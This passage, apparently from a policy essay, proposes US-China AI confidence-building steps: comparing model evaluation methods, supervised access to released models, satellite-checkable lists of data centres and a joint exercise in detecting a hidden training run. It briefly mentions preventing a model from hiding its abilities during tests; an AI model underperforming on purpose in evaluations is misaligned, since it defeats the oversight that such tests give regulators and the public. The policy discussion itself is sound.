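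Sharing test methods needs slightly more care, because a detailed test for biological or hacking skills can teach those skills. Officials could still compare how they set up tests, which results they consider dangerous and how they prevent a model from hiding its abilities. The United States knows more about Chinese models than China knows about American ones, because CAISI can download Chinese weights and test them without asking. American labs keep their best weights closed, so Beijing would have to rely on what Washington told it. The United States could correct this at little risk by letting Chinese testers question a released model under supervision.

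Lists of data centres would be the first step directly concerned with the pace of AI. They would also be the first that each country could check with its own satellites, so neither would have to trust the other about the largest sites. The lists would reveal less than an inspection would, and checking them for large discrepancies would show early whether a cap had any chance of working.

Engineers also need somewhere to test the more ambitious devices. In 1988, before the Soviet Union and the United States had agreed on how to verify limits on nuclear tests, each let the other's scientists bring instruments to its test site and measure an explosion. China and the United States could do something similar with AI. Each would open one ordinary data centre with no secret models inside, and the other's engineers would try to detect a training run that the hosts had deliberately hidden.
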